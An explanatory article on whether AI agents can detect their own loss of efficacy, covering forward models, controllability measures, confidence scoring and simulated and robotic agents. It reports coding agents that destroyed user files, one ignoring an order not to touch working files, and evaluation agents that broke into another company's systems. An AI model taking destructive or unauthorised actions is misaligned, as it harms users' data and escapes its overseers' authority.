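# Can AI agents monitor their own efficacy and detect when they are losing control?

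## What it means for an agent to monitor its own efficacy

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, such as a program that edits code until a test passes or a robot arm that picks up a cup. Its efficacy is the degree to which those actions achieve the goal. An agent monitors its own efficacy when an internal signal tracks whether its actions still have the effects it expects. It has lost control when its actions no longer have those effects, even if no internal signal registers the change. Psychologists study the human counterpart of this ability as the "sense of agency", and much of the vocabulary used for AI agents comes from their work and from the study of movement.

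An agent's ability to monitor its own efficacy matters most after an action fails and before the agent changes course. A well-documented example dates from July 2025, though it rests on a single user's account.

### The Gemini CLI incident

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding tool. Its language model reads a user's request, issues commands to the computer and reads the text that comes back. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out the tool, filed a bug report on GitHub, a code-sharing site, describing what it did to his files. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the event to 21 July 2025 and points to the bug report and a log of the session. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports Gupta's account of the steps as follows.

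1. Gupta asked the tool to rename a directory and move its contents into a new subdirectory.
2. The tool replied, correctly, that it could not rename a directory it was working inside. It proposed to create a new folder first and move the files afterwards.
3. It issued mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The command failed and no folder appeared, but the tool carried on as if the folder existed.
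4. It moved the files, one after another, to the missing folder. On Gupta's analysis the Windows move command renames a file when the destination does not exist, so every file received the same name and overwrote the one before it. Only the last survived.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the tool to reverse what it had done. It tried to recover files from a folder that had never existed, and failed.
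6. The tool then reported that it had lost the data and could not get it back.

Step 4 is the least certain part of the account. The database entry describes the log as a conversation in PowerShell, one of the two common command programs on Windows, but Microsoft documents a different behaviour for PowerShell's own move command. When the destination folder is missing, the first file takes the folder's name, and the command then displays an error because a file with that name already exists. If the moves ran that way, the later files should have stayed where they were, and the tool misread an error message. Press coverage does not settle which program carried out the moves. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which summarises a report by the news site Mashable, repeats the overwriting explanation and adds that Google did not respond to Mashable's questions.

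The misreading itself is less in doubt, because it appears in the tool's own output. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes a message in which Gemini attributed the loss to a folder command that "likely failed silently" and to move commands that it had "misinterpreted as successful". Gemini wrote that message with the results of the failure already in its context, so it is weak evidence about what happened inside the model at step 3. It does show that the tool could get the information it needed for the diagnosis. Gupta proposed a "read-after-write" check, in which the tool reads the disk after a command that changes something to see whether the change is there. Listing the directory once after step 3 would have been enough to show that the folder command had failed.

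### Prediction, observation and comparison

The incident contains most of the parts of a self-monitoring system. The action was the command to create a folder, and the predicted result was a folder at a certain place on the disk. The observed result would have been no folder, if Gemini CLI had checked. A forward model predicts what an action will lead to. Gemini CLI had at least an implicit one, since its next commands only made sense if the folder was there. A comparator compares the predicted result with the observed one, and the difference is the prediction error. Gemini CLI made no separate observation, so it used the prediction as the observed result and the error came out as zero.

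These terms come from research on how animals and people move. *The Forward Model* (Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea, 2021) traces the idea to the neurobiologist Roger Sperry's work on the control of limb and eye movements. When the brain prepares a voluntary movement, it also produces a copy of the motor command, called the "efference copy", and uses it to predict the sensory feedback. Comparators then check the prediction against the actual feedback. The cerebellum is a leading candidate for this role because it receives both the copy and the feedback. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) explains that a system can eventually reach its goal by waiting for feedback, comparing it with the goal and correcting itself, but it responds slowly to error. If it can predict the result of a movement, it can compare that with the desired result and correct the movement before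 making it. On this theory, people also feel that they did something themselves when the predicted and actual results match, and lose that feeling when they don't.

It helps for an artificial agent to keep two comparisons separate. Comparing the predicted outcome with the observed one tests the agent's forward model, while comparing the observed outcome with the desired one tests its efficacy. If an agent expects a command to fail, issues it anyway and observes the failure, its prediction error is zero, but it has not achieved the desired outcome.

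A comparator also catches errors only in the outcomes that its forward model predicts. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a later case, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair some software without touching the working files. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to clear out a test environment containing 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but in this case pointed to the live files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with about 7,300 files that it was supposed to delete. It then told the developer that it had broken something. If the post is accurate, each deletion worked as commanded, so a check of the kind Gupta wanted, performed on each one, would have found the file gone, as predicted, and raised no alarm. The forward model was wrong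 about what the files were, and only a higher-level prediction, such as "the working directory will be unchanged afterwards", would have exposed the mistake. The designer of a self-monitoring agent therefore has to choose which consequences it predicts, and that choice limits what the agent can notice.

### Low uncertainty is not control

An agent can be certain about what will happen next without being in control of it. A simple example with a button and a lamp shows why.

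Suppose that someone presses the button in half of all trials, at random, and a forward model predicts whether the lamp will light. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For an event with probability *p* it is

h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. An event with a probability of 90% (or of 10%) has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Controllability is the amount by which knowledge of the action improves the prediction:

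controllability = H(lamp) − H(lamp | action)

The first term is the lamp's entropy for an observer who cannot see the button, and the second is its average entropy for an observer who can. The formula gives a different result for each of three lamps.

| | Lights when pressed | Lights when not pressed | Entropy without the action | Entropy given the action | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
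| Steady lamp | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Responsive lamp | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Random lamp | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that monitors only the uncertainty of its forward model gets the same reading from the steady lamp and the responsive one, even though the button has no effect on the steady lamp and decides the responsive lamp's outcome nine times in ten. High uncertainty does not reliably indicate a lack of control either. An observer who cannot see the button finds the responsive lamp as unpredictable as the random one, and so cannot tell them apart.

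An agent can have control over an outcome and still fail to get what it wants. If the responsive lamp is reversed, so that it lights 10% of the time after a press and 90% of the time otherwise, controllability stays at 0.53 bits, but an agent that wants light and keeps pressing will mostly sit in the dark. Controllability is therefore necessary for efficacy but not sufficient. An agent can also get what it wants without having any control. With the steady lamp, it gets light 90% of the time whether or not it presses, so it deserves no credit for the result.

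Measured controllability also depends on how much the agent varies its behaviour. If someone presses the responsive lamp's button in 90% of trials, the measure drops to 0.21 bits. If they press it every time, it drops to zero, because there are no trials without a press for comparison. An agent that always does the same thing cannot learn from its own record whether its action has any effect. The record also doesn't help if a third factor drives both action and outcome. A person who presses a dead button every evening at dusk, beside a lamp with a light sensor, will see a near-perfect correlation between pressing the button and the lamp turning on. The earlier example assumes random pressing because that removes this problem.

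People regularly fall into these traps. Moore cites a survey which found that most pedestrian crossing buttons in New York do nothing. The lights change on a timer, and pedestrians who press the buttons seldom notice. Moore also describes how the sociologist James Henslin played dice with cab drivers in St. Louis in the 1960s and saw them throw hard for high numbers and gently for low ones. A comparator alone does little to correct such beliefs, because the pedestrian presses the button expecting the light to change, and it does, so the prediction matches the observation. Welniarz and colleagues accept that the comparator cannot account for the explicit judgement that one caused something, because that judgement also draws on context and background belief. Moore argues that people combine several cues and depend on whichever is most reliable at the time.

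The pedestrian would need a second prediction, made without reference to the button. Romain Ligneul and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-Sensitive Inference of Task Controllability*, found evidence that people do make one. Their participants explored a simple environment and had to predict what would come next. Their choices, decision times and brain activity fitted a process that runs two models side by side: an "actor" model that predicts the next event from the current situation and the person's own action, and a "spectator" model that leaves the action out. When the actor model predicts better, the person infers control. Activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference between the two models' prediction errors from moment to moment. Stress that participants could not escape biased the inference, lowering their estimates of control and making them rely more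 on the spectator model, and this effect depended on how anxious they were.

An artificial agent could copy the method by scoring each model after every trial by its surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to what happened. When the lamp is responsive, the spectator model gives each outcome a probability of 50% and always scores 1 bit. The actor model scores 0.15 bits in nine trials out of ten and 3.32 bits in the tenth, an average of 0.47. Its average advantage is 0.53 bits, which equals the controllability in the table. If the wire is then cut, the lamp lights half the time whatever anyone does. Until the actor model relearns, its average surprise is 1.74 bits while the spectator model's stays at 1, so the actor model is now worse by 0.74 bits. A running average of the difference between the two scores is an internal signal of lost control, and the agent can compute it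 without anyone outside labelling the failure.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that registers uncertainty also has to know which kind it is. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. Uncertainty about the random lamp is purely aleatoric for anyone who has watched it a thousand times. Uncertainty about an untried lamp is epistemic, and ten presses would resolve much of it.

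A single probability does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since 50% may describe a well-studied coin or reflect total ignorance. One common approach trains several forward models and checks whether they agree. Suppose two equally credible models predict the same event. If both assign it a probability of 50%, the combined forecast and the two individual forecasts each have an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one assigns 90% and the other 10%, the combined forecast is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual forecast has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Subtracting 0.47 from 1 leaves 0.53 bits, which measure the models' disagreement and which engineers treat as epistemic uncertainty. The same subtraction gave controllability, where the unknown was which action the agent took rather than which model is right.

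The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An agent can reduce epistemic uncertainty by looking, running a test or asking someone. Those steps don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the agent does better to leave a wider margin for error or choose an action whose outcome varies less. The uncertainty about whether Gupta's folder existed was epistemic and very easy to resolve.

Disagreement between models can fail to reveal an error, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake with high confidence. This risk is greatest out of distribution (in situations unlike the training data), where an agent most needs the warning. Low disagreement therefore does not show that the models are right.

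### Scoring a confidence signal

Researchers need to measure how well any internal signal tracks real failure. In many studies, they convert the signal into a confidence, which is a probability of success for each run (one complete attempt at a task). Sometimes they ask the agent for this probability directly. Two independent properties of these probabilities matter.

The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the runs to which a well-calibrated agent gives 70%, about 70% succeed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the runs into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

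ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |success rateᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of runs in group *b* and *N* the number of all runs. Zero is perfect.

The second property is discrimination, which is whether successes get higher confidence than failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

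An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still give no indication of which tasks it will fail. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 27 and states a 27% chance of success every time, its ECE is 0 because its stated probability matches its success rate. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives the same probability to failed and successful runs. A second agent with the same record states 90% for every task it goes on to complete and 80% for every task it goes on to fail. Its ECE is 0.61, which is very poor, but its AUROC is 1, and a rule to stop whenever confidence falls below 85% would catch every failure without interrupting any successful run.

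The second agent is far more useful for detecting lost control. Its numbers are wrong, but they differ between runs that fail and runs that succeed, so anyone with a record of past runs can map 80% to "will fail" and 90% to "will succeed". No such correction would work for the first agent. Calibration matters more when the agent has to weigh a risk, such as a 5% chance of deleting the wrong files against the nuisance of asking permission, because the decision then depends on the size of the number as well as the ranking. A study needs to report both measures to show how well an agent monitors its own efficacy.

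A high AUROC doesn't show that an agent can detect a loss of control. The agent may rank tasks well because it recognises hard ones before it starts, yet fail to lower its confidence when a command goes wrong halfway through. Knowing which tasks are hard is useful, but such an agent would still have moved Gupta's files, as Gemini CLI did. To detect a loss of control, an agent needs a signal that changes during the run, soon enough for it to act.

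Rare failures also make monitoring harder, because even a good alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 steps go wrong, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also goes off at 5% of the good steps. It will sound about 59 times, and only 9 of those will be real failures. If the agent halts and calls a human each time, most calls will be unnecessary, and the human will be inclined to switch the alarm off. The false alarms matter much less if the agent responds by listing a directory, since 50 unnecessary listings take almost no time. How accurate the alarm has to be therefore depends on what the agent does when it sounds.

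### From signal to cautious response

The most natural way to use an alarm is to respond cautiously, by slowing down, checking, asking, handing over to a person or stopping. But an agent can have an accurate alarm and still not respond cautiously, because its policy, the (usually learned) rule it uses to pick its next action, may not use the signal at all.

*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) separates four functions: monitoring makes some condition of the system available, evaluation interprets that condition, control changes what the system does next, and adaptation uses what was learned to change later behaviour. In its account, monitoring is metacognitive only when its result is available to evaluation or control, so a confidence score that researchers merely extract and record does not qualify.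 This definition describes a functional capacity and does not require conscious introspection, so an agent can monitor its efficacy in this sense without feeling anything.

The four functions come from a position paper, which proposes them as a way to organise the field and reports no experiment testing the scheme as a whole. The requirement is still sensible, because it splits one vague question into two that experiments can answer separately. The first is whether the signal is valid, meaning that it rises when the agent's actions stop working. The second is whether the agent uses the signal, changing its behaviour for the better when the signal rises. An agent could have an internal signal that tracks its own failure precisely and carry on regardless, or it could respond carefully to alarms that are unrelated to failure.

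Gemini CLI passed a small version of both tests at step 2, when it recognised that it could not rename the directory and changed its plan. It could identify this one limit, probably because the limit is a general fact that a language model can learn from text. But the result of a command the agent has just run on a particular computer is not in the training text, so the agent has to check it.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

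In writing on AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Here it has a narrower meaning, that the agent's actions no longer bring about the outcomes it aims at. The two can occur separately. For example, a coding agent that tries the same broken fix forty times has lost control over its outcome, but its user can still stop it.

The opposite combination, in which an agent is effective, confident and well calibrated but acts outside the authority that people gave it, is more serious. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A comparator that checks predicted against observed results detects no error when an unauthorised action succeeds.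 Detecting such an action requires comparing it with a record of what the agent is allowed to do, and that comparison should not depend on the agent alone.

The two kinds of control are connected because people who supervise an agent rarely watch every step, so they depend on it to tell them when something has gone wrong. A user who can interrupt a coding tool at any moment controls it in principle, but needs a reason to interrupt. Gupta found his when he looked for the new folder and could not see it, and by then the tool had already moved the files.

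## Simulated agents that estimate their own control

Self-monitoring is easiest to inspect in a simulated agent, because the designer writes both the internal signal and the response to it. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, which plays a video game in the style of "Lunar Lander". The agent steers a spaceship left or right around obstacles as it sinks at a fixed speed between two walls. The ship has no inertia, so every input moves it immediately. In some stretches, a drift pushes the ship sideways. Coloured walls mark some of these drifts, others are unmarked, and a third kind varies at random.

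### A lander with two estimates of control

The agent has two layers. The fast layer moves the ship towards a target position and compares each movement with the intended one. If the ship strays, the layer infers the force responsible and shifts its aim to compensate. The slow layer chooses the target position from a stored list of actions that suit the current situation. When it recognises a coloured wall, it can also make the fast layer steer against the drift.

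Each layer keeps a number that Kahl and colleagues call its "sense of control", without claiming that the agent experiences anything. The fast layer updates its number like this:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (match − old estimate)

The match scores the latest movement on a bell curve that peaks at the intended movement, so it falls as the ship strays. The term in brackets is a prediction error, the difference between how well this movement went and how well movements have been going. *K* is the Kalman gain, a quantity from control engineering that sets how far one new observation can shift an existing estimate. If *K* were 0, the agent would ignore the latest movement, and if it were 1, the agent would ignore all the earlier ones. For example, if the estimate is 0.8 and a drift lowers the match to 0.2, the new estimate is 0.62 with a gain of 0.3, 0.5 with a gain of 0.5, and 0.38 with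 a gain of 0.7.

The designer can fix the gain, *K*, or let the agent calculate it. If the agent calculates it, *K* rises when the layer's predictions are uncertain or far from the evidence, and falls when its prediction errors vary little. The agent therefore revises its estimate faster in confusing conditions than in steady ones.

The slow layer updates its own estimate every 50 milliseconds. It adds 0.1 if the fast layer's estimate is higher than its own, and subtracts 0.1 if the fast estimate is more than 0.1 lower, so one bad movement has little effect. If the slow estimate drops below a threshold, the agent abandons its current action and takes another from the list. It then stops monitoring for 300 milliseconds to give the new action time to work. Suppose the slow estimate is 0.8 when the fast one drops to 0.1 and stays there. The agent switches actions after 100 milliseconds if the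 threshold is 0.7, after 200 if it is 0.5, and after 300 if it is 0.3.

### Marked and hidden drifts

Kahl and colleagues describe two flights in detail. In the first, coloured walls marked the drift. The slow estimate dropped below the threshold, the agent chose new strategies, and the ship did not crash.

In the second flight the drift was hidden, so the slow layer had no cue for choosing how to compensate, and the fast layer had to correct for the drift alone. An obstacle appeared shortly afterwards, the slow layer found no strategy that worked, and the ship crashed. The agent got past the next two obstacles but crashed again at the last one, where it tried several strategies in quick succession and neither estimate had time to recover.

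The estimates fell when the ship got into trouble on the second flight, but the agent had no useful response. Changing strategy helps only if the list contains a better one and there is time to carry it out. If the agent runs through the whole list, the program refills it with the same actions, and Kahl and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce an endless loop of failed attempts. They suggest, but did not build, a version in which an empty list sharply cuts the slow estimate and prompts the agent to reconsider options it had rejected.

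Their wider test covered six levels under ten set-ups, for a total of 60 simulations. One set-up used the fast layer alone with a calculated gain. The other nine used both layers, with every combination of a fixed gain of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

| Change in setting | Strategy changes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | More | No fewer |
| Higher gain | Fewer | Not necessarily more |
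| Middle gain (0.5) | Not singled out | Fewest |

Kahl and colleagues plot the average number of crashes but discuss only the general pattern, which they call qualitative. Each average comes from six simulations, one per level, so the ranking is tentative. The gain also set both how quickly the fast estimate moved and how much weight automatic compensation had against the slow layer's strategy, so the test does not show whether a gain of 0.5 helped by improving the signal or the steering.

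Both estimates tended to be higher just after a change of strategy than just before it, yet changing strategy did not in itself reduce crashes. The update rules may explain why. The fast estimate measures whether the ship moved as intended, and the slow estimate follows the fast one. Neither rule has a term for obstacles, so a ship that flies as intended towards a rock keeps high estimates until it hits. The estimates may also rise after a change of strategy because the new intended movement is easier to match.

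The designers set almost everything in this agent, including its actions, thresholds and fixed gains. It adjusted its compensation and its two estimates during a flight, but it carried no experience from one level to the next. Kahl and colleagues propose that a later version could learn which strategies are reliable. The lander responded to a low estimate only by trying something else, but they suggest that a robot could respond more cautiously by warning its human partner, switching to a safer mode or asking for help.

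### Falling confidence as a bad sign

The lander's estimate falls when movements miss their target. The simulated agent in *Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tracks something more general, its confidence in its own model of what to do, and treats a fall in that confidence as bad.

Their agent uses active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent perceives, learns and acts by reducing a single quantity, its free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between its model of the world and its observations. It can do this by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. The designer expresses the agent's goals as predictions, using a probability distribution in which the preferred outcomes are likely, and the agent looks for plans that make those predictions come true. It scores each plan by its expected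 free energy, where lower is better. Plans score well if they should lead to preferred outcomes or teach the agent something about its surroundings.

Another number, the precision, sets how strongly these scores influence the choice. The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−precision × score). If two plans score 1 and 2, the agent chooses the better one with a probability of 98% at a precision of 4, 73% at a precision of 1, and 56% at a precision of 0.25. Low precision therefore means the agent puts little trust in its ranking of plans.

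Hesp and colleagues have the agent estimate this precision as it goes, and they call the estimate "subjective fitness". A higher level of the agent uses it to infer a positive or negative state called "valence". The term that updates the estimate is the "affective charge". In the usual mathematics of active inference, this is the average score of the agent's plans before an observation minus their average score after it. Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to a plan that scores 1 and 10% to a plan that scores 2, for an average of 1.1. If a surprising observation shifts the probabilities to 40% and 60%, the average rises to 1.6, so the charge is −0.5 and confidence falls. An ordinary prediction error shows only how far an outcome was from the expected one, while the sign of the charge also shows whether the observation supports or undermines the agent's preferred plans.

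Hesp and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated T-maze, a corridor that splits into a left and a right arm. The agent first had to learn the context it was in, and then the researchers reversed it. The mechanism handles the change in this order:

1. While the context is stable, observations support the plans that the agent already favours. The charge is positive and the estimated precision rises.
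2. The agent infers a positive valence and commits more firmly to its best-scoring plan.
3. The context reverses, and the trusted plan leads to an outcome that the agent's model rated as unlikely. Plans with worse scores now explain the observations better, so the charge turns negative.
4. The estimated precision falls and the agent infers a negative valence.
5. The agent spreads its choices more evenly over the available plans. Because it carries a belief about its valence forward, it can lower its confidence before the next choice instead of waiting for another failure.
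6. As the agent learns the new context, its scores become accurate again and its confidence can recover.

The agent learns the context and estimates its own precision, but the designers supply its preferences, its possible plans and the rule that ties low precision to negative valence. The agent therefore did not discover that losing control is bad. "Bad" here means a position on a scale the designers defined and that position's effect on later choices.

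Lower precision makes an agent more likely to choose plans that score lower, so it doesn't necessarily make the agent cautious. In a maze this is useful exploration, but an agent with access to someone's files could do more damage. It would become careful only if its plans included a safe one, such as looking before acting, and that plan scored well.

The charge can register a loss of control as it happens, but it gives no further warning once the agent has adapted to having no control. If an agent has learned that nothing it does matters, all its plans have the same score, so the average cannot change whatever happens, and the charge is zero.

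An earlier paper, *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013), links valence to learning speed instead. It defines valence as the rate at which free energy falls. When observations increasingly violate an agent's expectations, valence is negative and the agent learns faster. An agent could use both responses, trusting its old plans less and revising its model faster. Hesp and colleagues present their simulation as a first step and propose fitting the model to behaviour and brain responses next.

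### Do goals or predictions give people a sense of control?

The lander's design draws on the idea that people feel in control when the result of an action matches the predicted one. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea against a simpler one, that people feel in control when the result matches their goal. The two ideas are hard to separate because people usually act in ways they expect to succeed.

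The researchers separated them by giving false feedback. In each of two experiments, 16 participants used a pen and tablet to move an invisible cursor, while a cloak and a wooden cover hid their arms. One of four rectangles at the edges of the screen lit up, and the participant aimed a single fast stroke at it. The rectangle then turned green to signal a hit or red to signal a miss. The colour was usually false for half of the hits and near misses, but it was always red for wide misses. After some of the 480 trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100.

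If the brain predicts the result from the command it has just sent to the arm, it should detect that a stroke is going to miss. The two accounts therefore differ about strokes that miss.

| Stroke | Colour shown | Sense of control if predictions matter | Sense of control if goals matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red | Low | Low |
| Miss | Green | Low | High |
| Miss | Red | High | Low |

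The ratings followed the goals. In the first experiment, the researchers estimated that ratings were about 21 points higher after green than after red, and that the accuracy of the stroke made little difference. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one account fits the data than another, favoured a goals-only account over a predictions-only account by more than 10¹¹⁶ to 1. Because it compares only those two accounts, it doesn't show that predictions contribute nothing.

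One defence of the prediction account is that the brain's forecasts may be too coarse to register a near miss. The second experiment therefore included larger misses, up to 120 pixels outside the target in the main analysis. Ratings were 36 to 39 points higher after green than after red at every distance. Truthful feedback seemed to raise ratings more as the misses grew, by about 1 point for the smallest misses and 14 for the largest. Most of that increase probably comes from uneven numbers of trials. In the comparison with the largest misses, truthful feedback was green more often than false feedback, and green raised ratings by itself.

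Other objections are harder to dismiss. Schreiner and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed their own misses. They also concede that people may claim credit for good outcomes, which would produce the same pattern. An earlier experiment by the psychologists Sato and Yasuda suggests that predictions do matter. Their participants pressed keys that produced tones, and even after pressing the wrong key, they felt less in control if that key produced a tone it did not normally make. Schreiner and colleagues reply that this experiment excluded the errors participants failed to notice, which are the most informative for this question.

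The researchers also tested whether participants became more cautious after a mistake, as people often do, by asking them to follow many of the strokes with a second movement as quickly as they could. Participants did not slow down after an inaccurate stroke or after red feedback, and in the second experiment they started the second movement sooner after inaccurate strokes. Errors may have been too common to attract attention, since 69% of strokes missed in the first experiment and 76% in the second.

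The bottom row of the table shows the main risk for an artificial agent. An agent that monitors only prediction error raises no alarm when it fails as predicted, so it can keep failing. It also raises an alarm when it succeeds unexpectedly.

But an agent that copied people would sometimes overestimate its control. Participants who missed but saw green felt responsible for a success that their stroke had not caused. Schreiner and colleagues describe similar results from studies in which people steered a dot with arrow keys while a computer blocked every wrong keypress. The participants had less control over the dot but reported more, because the dot reached its target more reliably. An agent that monitors only whether it reaches its goals would likewise take credit for help, luck or a faulty success message.

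An agent that keeps both comparisons can tell these cases apart. If it reaches its goal after predicting that it would not, it should check its model or the feedback before relying on the same action again. If it misses the goal as predicted, its model is sound and it needs a different plan. The lander cannot tell these cases apart because its update rule uses one number for both the intended and the predicted movement. Active inference also makes the distinction easy to lose because it expresses goals as predictions, so a designer would have to record goals and predictions separately.

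### Agents that must infer their own actions

The prediction account assumes that the brain keeps a copy of each motor command. Many versions of active inference have no such copy, so the agent has to infer its past actions from what it observes. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared these agents with others that know their past actions.

One of the two tasks was a grid of nine tiles. The agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, and six of the 256 possible plans were optimal. At first, it did not know where each move would take it. Some agents knew which moves they had made and only had to consider what to do next. The others also had to infer which plan best explained the tiles they had visited so far, and then decide whether to continue with it. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 180 attempts.

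Not knowing their own actions made surprisingly little difference to the agents. All ten agents that knew their actions reached the goal at attempt 37, and all ten that had to infer them did so at attempt 38. Both groups then became less reliable, with success falling below 50% on some attempts. The deeper drops were among the agents that had to infer their actions. From about attempt 60, success mostly stayed above 60%.

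Free energy was a poor indicator of these failures. Its average fell over training, as the theory requires, even though the agents sometimes missed the goal after learning to reach it. Both kinds of agent also came to rate some inferior plans as more probable than optimal ones, and the researchers leave the full explanation to future work. So an agent can fit its observations well while its choice of plan gets worse.

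The task also made actions easier to infer. The agent always saw which tile it was on, and every move had a fixed result, so a change of tile usually revealed the move. With random drifts like the lander's, either the agent or the drift could have caused the same change.

Inferring actions from their results also weakens any test of controllability, because such a test compares what happens with and without an action. An agent might see a lamp light up and conclude that it pressed the button. If it counts that inferred press as evidence, the button will seem to work even when it is disconnected. To detect the disconnection, the agent needs a record of its presses that does not depend on the lamp.

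## A robot car that slows down when its predictions disagree

The lander's estimates of control fell only after its movements had begun to go wrong, which is too late for a vehicle heading for a wall. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) built robots that slow down before a collision, when several neural networks give different predictions about whether one is coming.

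Kahn and colleagues used a small radio-controlled car and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Both learned to avoid obstacles by trial and error. A robot has to crash to learn what leads to a crash, but a fast crash can wreck it. The researchers therefore wanted the robots to have their early crashes at low speed, and to speed up only where their predictions had become reliable.

### From disagreement to speed

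The car's forward model takes a camera image and a planned sequence of steering and speed commands, and predicts whether the car will hit something in the next two seconds. Switches on the front of the car register each collision, so nobody has to label the training data by hand.

Five networks make this prediction. Each one trains on its own random resample of the car's experience, in which some moments appear several times and others not at all. Common situations appear often in all five resamples, so the networks tend to agree about them, but their predictions can diverge in rare ones. The program also switches off a few random units inside each network at every prediction, which produces more variants with little extra computation. It uses the spread of the predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

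Each network produces a score *f*, which can be any number. The logistic function L(*y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*y*)) turns a score into a probability. The car uses a deliberately pessimistic one:

collision risk = L(mean of *f* + *λ* × standard deviation of *f*)

The designer chooses *λ*, which sets how much disagreement counts. The risk then enters the cost of each plan:

cost = task cost + collision risk × *c* × speed²

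The task cost grows as the car departs from its target speed, and *c* sets the weight of a crash. Because the formula multiplies the risk by the square of the speed, disagreement adds little to the total cost at a crawl and a lot at full speed. The car compares 49 fixed plans, carries out the first step of the one with the lowest total cost, and then compares them again. When the networks disagree, slow plans have the lowest total cost, so the car slows down without a separate rule for doing so.

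In this simplified example with invented numbers, the standard deviation is added directly to the probability, and a fixed limit replaces the cost. Two scenes both have a mean collision risk of 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.02 in the first and 0.20 in the second. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.12 and 0.30. If risk times speed squared must not exceed 1.2, the car can drive at up to √(1.2 / 0.12), or about 3.2 metres per second, in the first scene and 2.0 in the second. A car that used only the mean could drive at up to 3.5 in both.

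The real formula adds the standard deviation to the score before converting it to a probability, because the logistic curve is almost flat near 0 and 1. Scores of −10 and −5 become probabilities of 0.005% and 0.7%, so a large disagreement between scores nearly vanishes when measured in probabilities. If the mean score is −6 and the standard deviation is 4, a *λ* of 1 raises the collision risk from 0.2% to 12%.

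### Gentler crashes and slower learning

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. When *λ* was zero, the quadrotor came close to the target speed but crashed at high speed while learning. Higher values of *λ* lowered crash speeds but slowed learning, and with large values the quadrotor never reached its best performance.

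To test whether any penalty on speed would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor fly worse without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but it flew very poorly. Raising *c* did not make training safer. The disagreement between the networks must therefore have carried information about where the danger was. However, the researchers ran this comparison only in simulation, with 50 networks, ten times as many as the physical robots could run in real time.

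A real quadrotor then learned to fly around one obstacle at a target of 1.6 metres per second. A human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. With *λ* at 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions than with *λ* at 0, especially at high speed, but it learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it may have settled into a poor strategy, or that its uncertainty estimates were too high, which they say makes a robot "perpetually scared".

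The evidence from the car is weaker. Its target speed was 1.2 metres per second, and it could hit obstacles at full speed. With *λ* at 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with *λ* at 0, and it drove at a comparable speed. By the end of training, almost 70% of runs were free of collisions with either setting, so the uncertainty term reduced high-speed crashes during training but didn't make the trained car better at avoiding collisions. The researchers ran only two experiments per setting, and a difference of 13% could easily be due to chance.

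### Networks that agree and are wrong

The car slows down for an unfamiliar scene only if its networks disagree about it. Suppose it has always driven among cardboard boxes and now approaches a glass door. All five networks have learned that a clear view means a clear path, so they might all estimate the risk at about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under the limit in the earlier illustration, the car could drive at 6.3 metres per second, twice as fast as in the familiar scene. Resampling the car's past drives does not help, because none of them included a glass door.

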